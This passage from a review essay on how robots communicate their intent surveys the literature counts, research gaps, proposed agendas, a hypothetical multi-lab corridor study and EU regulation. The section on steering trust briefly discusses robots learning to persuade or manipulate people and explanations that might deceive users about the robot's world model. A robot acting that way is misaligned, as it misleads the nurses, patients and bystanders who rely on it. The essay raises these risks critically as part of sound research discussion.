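| Dropped: not about a robot's motion intent, including remote-controlled devices and automated vehicles | 210 |
| Dropped: unsuitable format, such as surveys and near-duplicates | 36 |
| Dropped: no approach or prototype | 4 |
| Kept | 48 |

(The published figures add up to 823, one too many.) The reviewers then added 29 papers from reference lists, for a total of 77.

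The counts of 305 papers on human intent and 48 on robot intent, a ratio of more than six to one, cannot be compared fairly. The 48 had to meet several other criteria, and the papers excluded as system design or as not about robot intent may include work on legible motion planning and vehicle displays. The 305 may also include papers in which people tell a robot what they want, for instance with a gesture, rather than the robot inferring it.

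For robot intent to match human intent in number of papers, about 60% of the 430 papers in those two groups would have to be about it. That seems unlikely, since the groups also include papers on remote-controlled devices and aesthetics. Human intent probably got more attention in this set of papers, but the table doesn't show how much more.

More recent reviews do not replace these counts because they cover different topics. *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) covers how to measure what users understand, and Marfil and colleagues examine how robots can use causal models to explain themselves. The counts therefore stop at about 2023, before most of the work on VLAs and several of the best experiments on intent signals.

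### Research under other names

The fourth premise is the weakest. Researchers have worked on legible motion since at least 2013. Tran and colleagues found 620 publications on external displays for automated vehicles, about eight times as many as Pascher and colleagues included in their whole review. Anyone who says intent communication is underexplored has to explain why this work doesn't count.

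Pascher and colleagues' figures support the objection. More than a third of the papers they reviewed (29 of 77) came from reference lists, so a search for "intent" missed many papers they considered relevant. Some may have been missed only because they were in other databases. But the reviewers also found that researchers used terms such as "situational awareness", "forthcoming operation" and "robot signaling system" for similar ideas. They wrote in 2023 that the subject had "recently received increased research interest".

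Head-worn augmented reality displays carry a quarter of the signals in that review (43 of 172). The wider literature on robots and virtual or augmented reality is much larger, although search totals can exaggerate its size. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) started with 6,527 search results, of which 2,872 were duplicates. After full-text review of 328 articles, it kept 33, because it covered only empirical studies of social robots. The search was not limited to studies of intent, so these counts don't measure how much research there is on showing people what a robot is going to do.

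Some work on intent is also published as research on explanation. Marfil and colleagues use "explanation" for accounts of a robot's future actions as well as its completed ones. Wallkötter and colleagues include intent among the things an explainable robot reveals. In military research, much of the work on intent is called agent transparency. None of the 22 papers that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues kept is about military robots, although their form had a category for such robots.

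New papers that do use the word "intent" keep appearing. *CoRI* (2025) is about robots that interact physically with people, *Mirror Skin* (2025) uses a robot's surface to show where the robot intends to touch someone, and *Multimodal Interaction and Intention Communication for Industrial Robots* (2025) covers factories. The comparisons by Cohen and colleagues and by Schreiter and colleagues followed in 2026.

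With all of this work included, researchers have not neglected intent communication as a whole, and they have studied in some depth how robots can signal their next movement. But the extra literature is narrower than its size suggests. According to Pascher and colleagues, vehicle displays mainly give the vehicle's state, such as whether it is yielding, or tell pedestrians what to do. Legible motion can reveal a destination only if it is one of a few the observer already has in mind. Augmented reality often shows a path. None of these gives much help to the nurse who wants to know what the robot will do if the lift is full.

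### What is still scarce

Words are the obvious way to communicate a goal or a conditional plan, yet only 11 of the 172 signals that Pascher and colleagues found use text or speech. None of their four types of intent is specifically for what a robot would do if something changed. This is partly because their review covered motion intent, and a different review might find more announcements of goals. Robots using Gong and Zhang's method announce their purposes, and military displays show plans to trained operators. Communicating conditional plans to lay people looks like a real gap, and the dataset by Wachowiak and colleagues shows that people ask about such plans.

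A little research covers robots that change their plans. In a 2018 study by Bolano and colleagues, a robot arm sometimes had to reroute itself to avoid a collision. Screens in the workspace and a spoken description of the new destination helped people understand where the arm was going. This is the easy case, because the robot corrects its announcement in good time. The 2026 comparisons of signals did not test the harder case, in which the robot withdraws a signal after somebody has stepped aside.

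Understanding a signal may not be enough to avoid a conflict. In another 2018 study, by Aubert and colleagues, a person and a robot took items from the same three bins, and small displays showed which bin the robot would use next. The displays alone did not significantly reduce how often the two got in each other's way, though combining displays with expressive motion worked better than either alone. In the newer hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, it was also unclear how much the signal itself helped.

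Intent signals are also designed for some audiences more than others. In Pascher and colleagues' review, 94 of the 172 signals are for observers who supervise the robot, and only 23 are for bystanders. Bystanders include people with no training, such as hospital visitors.

Field trials are rare, but it is hard to tell from the reviews how rare. Pascher and colleagues classed 42 papers as set in a workplace, 5 in a home and 2 outdoors, while 28 had no particular setting. These categories describe the scenario, not where the study took place, so a "home" can be a kitchen table in a laboratory. Of the 22 papers on explanation that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues included in their review, 18 used only simulation. One field trial is the museum study by Schreiter and colleagues, who also cite a 2022 field study of robots that communicate through motion.

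None of these reviews records how long studies lasted, so the shortage of long-term research on intent is an inference from individual experiments, in which most participants met the robot only once. Research on explanation has begun to address longer periods, in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, but only in simulation.

Shortages like these do not show that intent has been studied less well than explanation. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that only about 0.7% of papers on explainable AI report evidence from evaluations with people. The share seems higher for explainable robots and agents, since 59% of the papers in Anjomshoae and colleagues' review had a user study, though often of a fairly simple scenario. The defensible claim is that researchers know little about how people use announcements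 of goals, conditions and changes over time in real places, and they may know just as little about how people use explanations there.

### Why the gaps might exist

One proposed cause is the habit of answering "why?" after the event. A system that waits for a question will usually speak too late for the visitor. There is some evidence of the habit, even allowing for the bias in the search by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, who observe that robots generally give causal explanations once the behaviour is over. As recently as 2026, Love and colleagues built HEXAR to respond to a user's query. It is conjecture that this habit has held back work on intent. Many of the people who work on intent come from motion planning and interface design, where research does not start from a question about the past.

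The separation between research communities is better documented. Pascher and colleagues report little exchange between people who study robots and those who study vehicle displays, and suggest that each field could try techniques that work in the other. Vehicle research also has its own reviews of explanation, such as *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025). But this separation mainly explains why the literature looks smaller than it is. It might also slow progress if each group tests signals that another has already tried, but none of the reviews measures that.

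Learned policies probably didn't cause any past neglect of intent communication. Of the 62 papers Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, only 3 described agents that used neural networks, while 9 described agents that used BDI programs, which store intentions explicitly. Another 22 didn't specify how their agents worked. Many of the robots and agents in the older literature could have looked up what they were going to do. Learned policies could well make the gap harder to close from now on, especially for goals and conditional plans, because a policy without a longer-term plan may have nothing to announce beyond its next movements.

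The last proposed cause is that real-time studies are hard to run. Researchers can test an explanation of a past action by showing people a sentence on a screen, but testing a turn signal properly requires a working robot, a corridor and people who have to move out of the robot's way. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that limited space and hardware encourage researchers to use simulation, and that the pandemic may have added to this. Anjomshoae and colleagues suspect that some researchers lacked the time or participants for a user study. These are reasonable guesses by reviewers, who did not ask the researchers concerned. Pascher and colleagues add that researchers often have only one kind of robot and use whatever means of communication it has, which helps explain why there are so few systematic comparisons.

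Cost explains the lack of field trials better than it explains a general lack of research on communicating intent, because researchers can test a signal cheaply online, as Cohen and colleagues did.

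## What a coherent research agenda would need

More field trials would do little to close these gaps if every team kept using its own terms, tasks and measures. Several groups of researchers have proposed agendas for the field, which overlap but differ on what a robot should do about people's trust.

### The agendas already proposed

| Agenda | What it asks for | How it treats trust |
|---|---|---|
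| Anjomshoae and colleagues (2019) | Connect explanations to the software that makes the decisions, fit them to the person and context, and measure how people receive them | A benefit of good explanations |
| Wallkötter and colleagues (2019) | Track what people expect of the robot, learn which signals suit which robot and setting, and find out why explanations don't make teams faster | Something that needs objective measures |
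| Setchi and colleagues (2020) | Explanations that adapt to audience and purpose, models of trust, and ways to sense it in real time | Possibly a quantity to control |
| Sakai and Nagai (2021) | Robots whose decisions people can interpret, and which estimate how the user decides, select what to say and put it in a suitable form | A relationship to maintain |

All four want robots to take account of what a person already knows or expects. Setchi and colleagues imagine a robot that helps someone with early dementia get ready for a family visit. It notices that the person's speech is unclear, finds dentures on the table and offers them. When the person looks confused, the robot says only that they need the dentures to talk with their family, but it can give the carer its full reasoning.

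Few existing methods could do this. Of the 25 methods Sakai and Nagai classify, 4 estimate how the user makes decisions, and none meets more than two of their four requirements. In the earlier review by Anjomshoae and colleagues, only 16% of studies adapted explanations to the user.

The agendas differ on where to start. Sakai and Nagai first want the robot to learn for itself how to represent its choices in a form people can interpret. Setchi and colleagues start with how much freedom the robot has, using Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 2 the robot should explain a set of alternatives, at level 5 a decision that needs approval, and at level 8 what it has already done. Wallkötter and colleagues put more weight on measuring the effects of explanations. Their questions are the easiest to start on, because researchers can test explanations from a hand-written planner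 without waiting for robots that learn interpretable representations.

None of these lists includes a check on whether a robot's explanations are true. The question did come up at a workshop in Busan in August 2023, which about 40 people attended in person or online. *Human-Robot Interaction for Explainability in Robotics* (IEEE RO-MAN, 2023) reports that participants discussed whether easily understood spoken explanations might deceive people about how the robot represents the world. They also asked how to avoid overloading people who have not yet learned which of a robot's signals to watch.

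### Should a robot steer people's trust?

Setchi and colleagues ask whether trust could be a control variable, a quantity that a system measures and adjusts. The robot would estimate a person's trust from their attention, gestures and body language, and change its explanations to suit. They suggest that signs of trust in health care could include emotional feedback, physical and visual contact, and willingness to cooperate. These signs are doubtful, since a patient may cooperate because he is frightened or does not understand what is happening.

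A robot that regulates a person's trust also needs a target for it. If the target is high trust, the robot will learn to persuade. Setchi and colleagues themselves warn that trust is not always desirable, because a system could exploit it to mislead or manipulate people. If the target is trust that matches the robot's reliability, the robot has to know how reliable it is in the case at hand, and it could then simply tell the person.

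Sakai and Nagai are more concerned with keeping trust. They say people commonly believe that robots do not lie and that what robots know is always correct, and they want explanations that preserve such beliefs. They also suggest that a robot could express regret when it does something a person dislikes. Preserving the belief that robots do not lie is reasonable if the robot is truthful. But the nurse would be better off not believing that the robot's knowledge is always correct, because it will eventually make an error, such as mistaking a reflection for a trolley.

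Atf and Lewis argue, on the contrary, that nobody can impose genuine trust on people without manipulation or deceit, and that the most appropriate approach is to give people reasons to trust. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) likewise aims to close the gap between how much people trust a robot and what it can do. It adds that people's habit of attributing thoughts to robots can mislead them, but that designers can also use it to make interaction smoother.

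Giving reasons may not be enough for a nurse who is too busy to listen. If the robot detects that she accepts every verdict without looking, it could ask her to open the lid of the next tray. This openly influences how much she relies on the robot, and she can see why. A workable rule might let the robot's estimate of a person's attention or confusion affect when it speaks, how much it says and whether it asks for a check. The estimate should not affect which cause the robot gives for its behaviour.

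### What researchers would have to agree on

Results are hard to compare when studies use the same word for different things. Wallkötter and colleagues found that "accuracy" in one study meant how well a robot performed after a lesson, while in another it meant how well people thought they could predict the robot's moves. Many papers also didn't state what kind of explanation they tested, so readers had to infer it from the experimental design.

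Researchers do not have to choose between "transparency" and "explainability" to fix this. It would be enough for every paper to report five facts:

- what the robot communicated, such as a reason, its current state or its next movement
- who received it
- how long before or after the action it came
- which channel carried it
- what the robot's software used to produce it

A reviewer could then put studies of legible motion, vehicle displays and spoken announcements in the same table, even if their titles use different terms.

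To tell a false explanation from one that people misunderstood, researchers need a record of each statement the robot makes. The robot should store the time, its plan or output at that moment, its software version and any later change of plan. A robot that runs a vision-language-action model (VLA) may have no plan to store, but it can save the camera images, the generated text and the movements so that researchers can rerun the network with different text. On a hospital ward, those images would show patients, so the hospital might keep them only for the seconds around each statement, or only during a trial.

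Shared tasks would help researchers tell whether two teams' findings conflict or the teams tested different situations. Wallkötter and colleagues recommend the procedure that Baraka and colleagues used for a robot's lights, which was to collect ideas for light patterns from people online and then test the patterns in both a virtual and a physical study. A shared task could similarly come as video clips, a simulation and a floor plan for a real corridor, so that a laboratory without a robot could still contribute. The accompanying dataset should include changes of plan and some false statements, because people can't catch an error if every statement they hear is true. Teams will tune their robots to a task once it is public, so the organisers should keep some test situations private.

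Researchers need to choose their outcome measures before anyone sees the data. Wallkötter and colleagues list 18 papers that measured trust, often with the researchers' own scales. Nine reported an improvement, one found no significant effect and eight ran no statistical test. For efficiency, three found an improvement, four found no significant effect and two ran no test. A team that records trust, errors, speed and workload, and decides afterwards which to emphasise, has a good chance of finding something that improved. For intent communication, the main outcomes could be whether people predict what the robot will do and whether they act safely, with trust as a secondary measure.

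Researchers should also report null results and limitations more fully. Anjomshoae and colleagues rated the discussion of limitations as good in only 9 of the 62 papers they reviewed.

Finally, researchers need to test the same method in more than one setting. Wallkötter and colleagues found little work on how well individual methods perform across scenarios, and participants at the IEEE RO-MAN workshop listed the transfer of results as an open question. A robot that explains itself well in a kitchen may not do so in a warehouse. If separate studies test different methods in the two places, researchers cannot tell whether the setting or the method caused a difference in results.

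### A study in detail

Suppose five laboratories want to know whether the best way to announce a robot's plan depends on how rushed people are. The following design and its numbers are hypothetical.

Each laboratory builds the same corridor, which ends at a lift and has a passage on the left leading to a ramp. A delivery robot with an explicit route planner stops in front of the lift. Eight seconds later the doors open, but the lift is full, so the planner switches to the ramp. The robot is due to set off to the left three seconds after that.

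A participant is carrying boxes from a shelf in the passage and keeps crossing the strip of floor the robot needs. The calm setting has no time limit. In the urgent setting, an alarm sounds and the participant has one minute, shown on a wall clock, to find and deliver an emergency kit from the same shelf. The settings are otherwise identical. The robot says one of three sentences.

| Intent | Sentence | Time before the robot is due to move | What the participant has to work out |
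|---|---|---|---|
| Next movement | "Turning left." | 2 seconds | Nothing, but there is little time to react |
| Goal | "I am taking these samples to the laboratory." | 11 seconds | Which way the robot will go |
| Condition | "If the lift is full, I will turn left." | 11 seconds | Whether the lift is full |

The robot says each sentence as soon as its planner can support it. "Turning left" would have been false before the doors opened. The study compares a late, simple announcement with early ones that demand more thought, which is the choice a designer faces. It cannot separate the effects of wording and timing, but a follow-up could by playing all three sentences two seconds before the robot moves.

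Pairing each of the three sentences with each of the two settings gives six groups. The researchers assign each participant to one group at random, and every laboratory runs all six. Nobody takes part twice, because someone who had already seen the robot turn left would expect it to do so again.

When the robot is due to move, its software holds it still. Floor sensors measure safe action by recording whether the participant is clear of the strip the robot was about to cross. A researcher then asks what the robot was about to do, and the participant answers in their own words. Stopping the robot lets researchers collect both measures from one encounter without anyone being hit. The method misses people who would have jumped aside at the last second. Some participants will also be clear of the strip by luck, but random assignment should spread them evenly across groups.

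Measuring both outcomes helps to explain the result. People who predict the turn but are still in the way probably understood the sentence too late, while those who are out of the way but predict wrongly may just be keeping their distance from the robot. Before analysing either outcome, the researchers compare every sentence with the planner's log and report any mismatches.

The main comparison is between the condition and the next movement. With two settings and two outcomes it takes four tests, so the researchers divide the usual 5% significance threshold by four, to 1.25%. They assume that 70% of people act safely after one sentence and 85% after the other, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They assume the same percentages for correct predictions. The number of people needed in each group is

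n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, z₁ is 2.50 for the significance threshold and z₂ is 0.84 for the 80% chance. This gives 3.34² × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.15², or 168 people.

| What the study should be able to detect | People per group | Total in six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 70% in one setting | 168 | 1,008 |
| 80% against 70% in one setting | 413 | 2,478 |
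| An advantage of 85% over 70% in the calm setting that vanishes (70% each) in the urgent one | 376 | 2,256 |

The last row matters most, because the laboratories set out to learn whether the setting changes the answer. Finding a significant difference in the calm setting and none in the urgent one would not settle this, because the two differences could still be about the same size. The researchers have to test directly whether the two differences differ from each other, which takes more than twice as many people as the comparison in the first row. At 15 minutes each, 2,256 people would take 564 hours, or about 113 hours per laboratory. The goal sentence is not part of the main comparison, so leaving it out would cut the total to 1,504 people. One laboratory would struggle to run this study, but five could manage it if they agreed on the corridor, the sentences and the measures beforehand.

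### What regulators and standards bodies require

Some manufacturers will soon have to make robots announce their intent, whether or not researchers agree on how they should do it. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Its safety requirements, published in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), say that a machine designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, tell its operators "what it is going to do and why" in a form they can understand. The machine must therefore communicate both its intent and its reason before it acts.

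The clause applies only to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", so it probably excludes a delivery robot with a hand-written route planner. It is unclear whether it covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The clause belongs to an ergonomics section on reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it does not mention bystanders such as the hospital visitor. It also does not specify how to test whether an announcement is understandable or true.

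Another clause does more for people nearby. A machine must give a warning by sound or light before it starts if the operator cannot make sure that the danger zone is empty and the machine cannot prevent itself from starting while someone is there. People in the zone must then have time to leave or prevent the start. The rule requires a machine to announce its movement when it starts up, but not when it is already moving and about to turn in a corridor.

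The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions made by their software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for a year and, according to the text on EUR-Lex, serve exclusively to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The clause doesn't entitle the nurse to an explanation or researchers to the data. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, as well as research machinery for temporary use in laboratories.

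Machines with AI safety components used to face duties under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. An amendment to these rules came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that it removes the overlap by exempting such machines from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. In exchange, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* leave the clause on planned actions unchanged. The new requirements may still add to it, since the Council of the European Union (2026) lists a lack of transparency among the risks that the AI Act's high-risk rules address.

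Technical standards so far offer manufacturers little help with the clause. Certifico lists EN ISO 12100 and parts of EN 1005 and EN 614 beside the ergonomics section. These general standards cover risk assessment, physical effort and ergonomic design, but not how far ahead a robot should announce a turn. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has adopted the draft described by Winfield and colleagues, now IEEE 7001-2021. It defines levels of transparency, but a purchaser or regulator still has to decide which level a given robot should reach.

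Robot safety standards deal mainly with preventing injury. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that have to balance actively, such as many humanoids, was still in development that year. These robots complicate intent communication as well as safety. A wheeled robot that has announced a left turn can stop at any time without much danger, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person beside it. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional risks. A humanoid may therefore need to tell people in advance that it will stop by, for instance, crouching or stepping back.

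### The case against a single agenda

Settings may differ too much for common methods to make sense. Sakai and Nagai contrast a disaster site, where a robot may have no time to explain itself, with a home, where it can communicate freely. Explanations also matter more in the home because the robot's tasks there often differ from the person's own. Testing one method of explanation in both settings might produce a compromise that suits neither.

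The same score on a measure can be good or bad depending on who is tested. It is a success if a military robot's own squad can predict its movements, but if the enemy can predict them equally well, somebody may get killed. Armies are also unlikely to publish logs of how their robots make decisions, so a shared dataset would mostly cover civilian robots.

Another objection is that an experiment with three fixed sentences may leave out much of what makes explanations work, such as the nurse's follow-up question. Papagni and Koeszegi regard plausible explanations as negotiated between the parties in a particular context, and Anjomshoae and colleagues note that an explanation may take more than one exchange. The objection applies more strongly to giving reasons than to announcing intent, because a visitor with two seconds to step aside has no time to negotiate.

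Agreeing on measures too early could also make the wrong ones standard. If every laboratory had adopted a trust questionnaire in 2019, the field would now have a large, consistent set of results that could not distinguish justified from misplaced trust.

These objections apply more to shared methods than to shared reporting. A hospital and an army can use different robots, signals and tasks, and still record when a statement came, what the software based it on and what people did next. The worked study would also help show how much the settings can share. If the early conditional sentence worked best both with and without time pressure, designers could use it in other settings with some confidence. If time pressure reversed the ranking, hospitals and emergency teams would need separate research on what robots should announce, and researchers could only discover this by comparing similar records.
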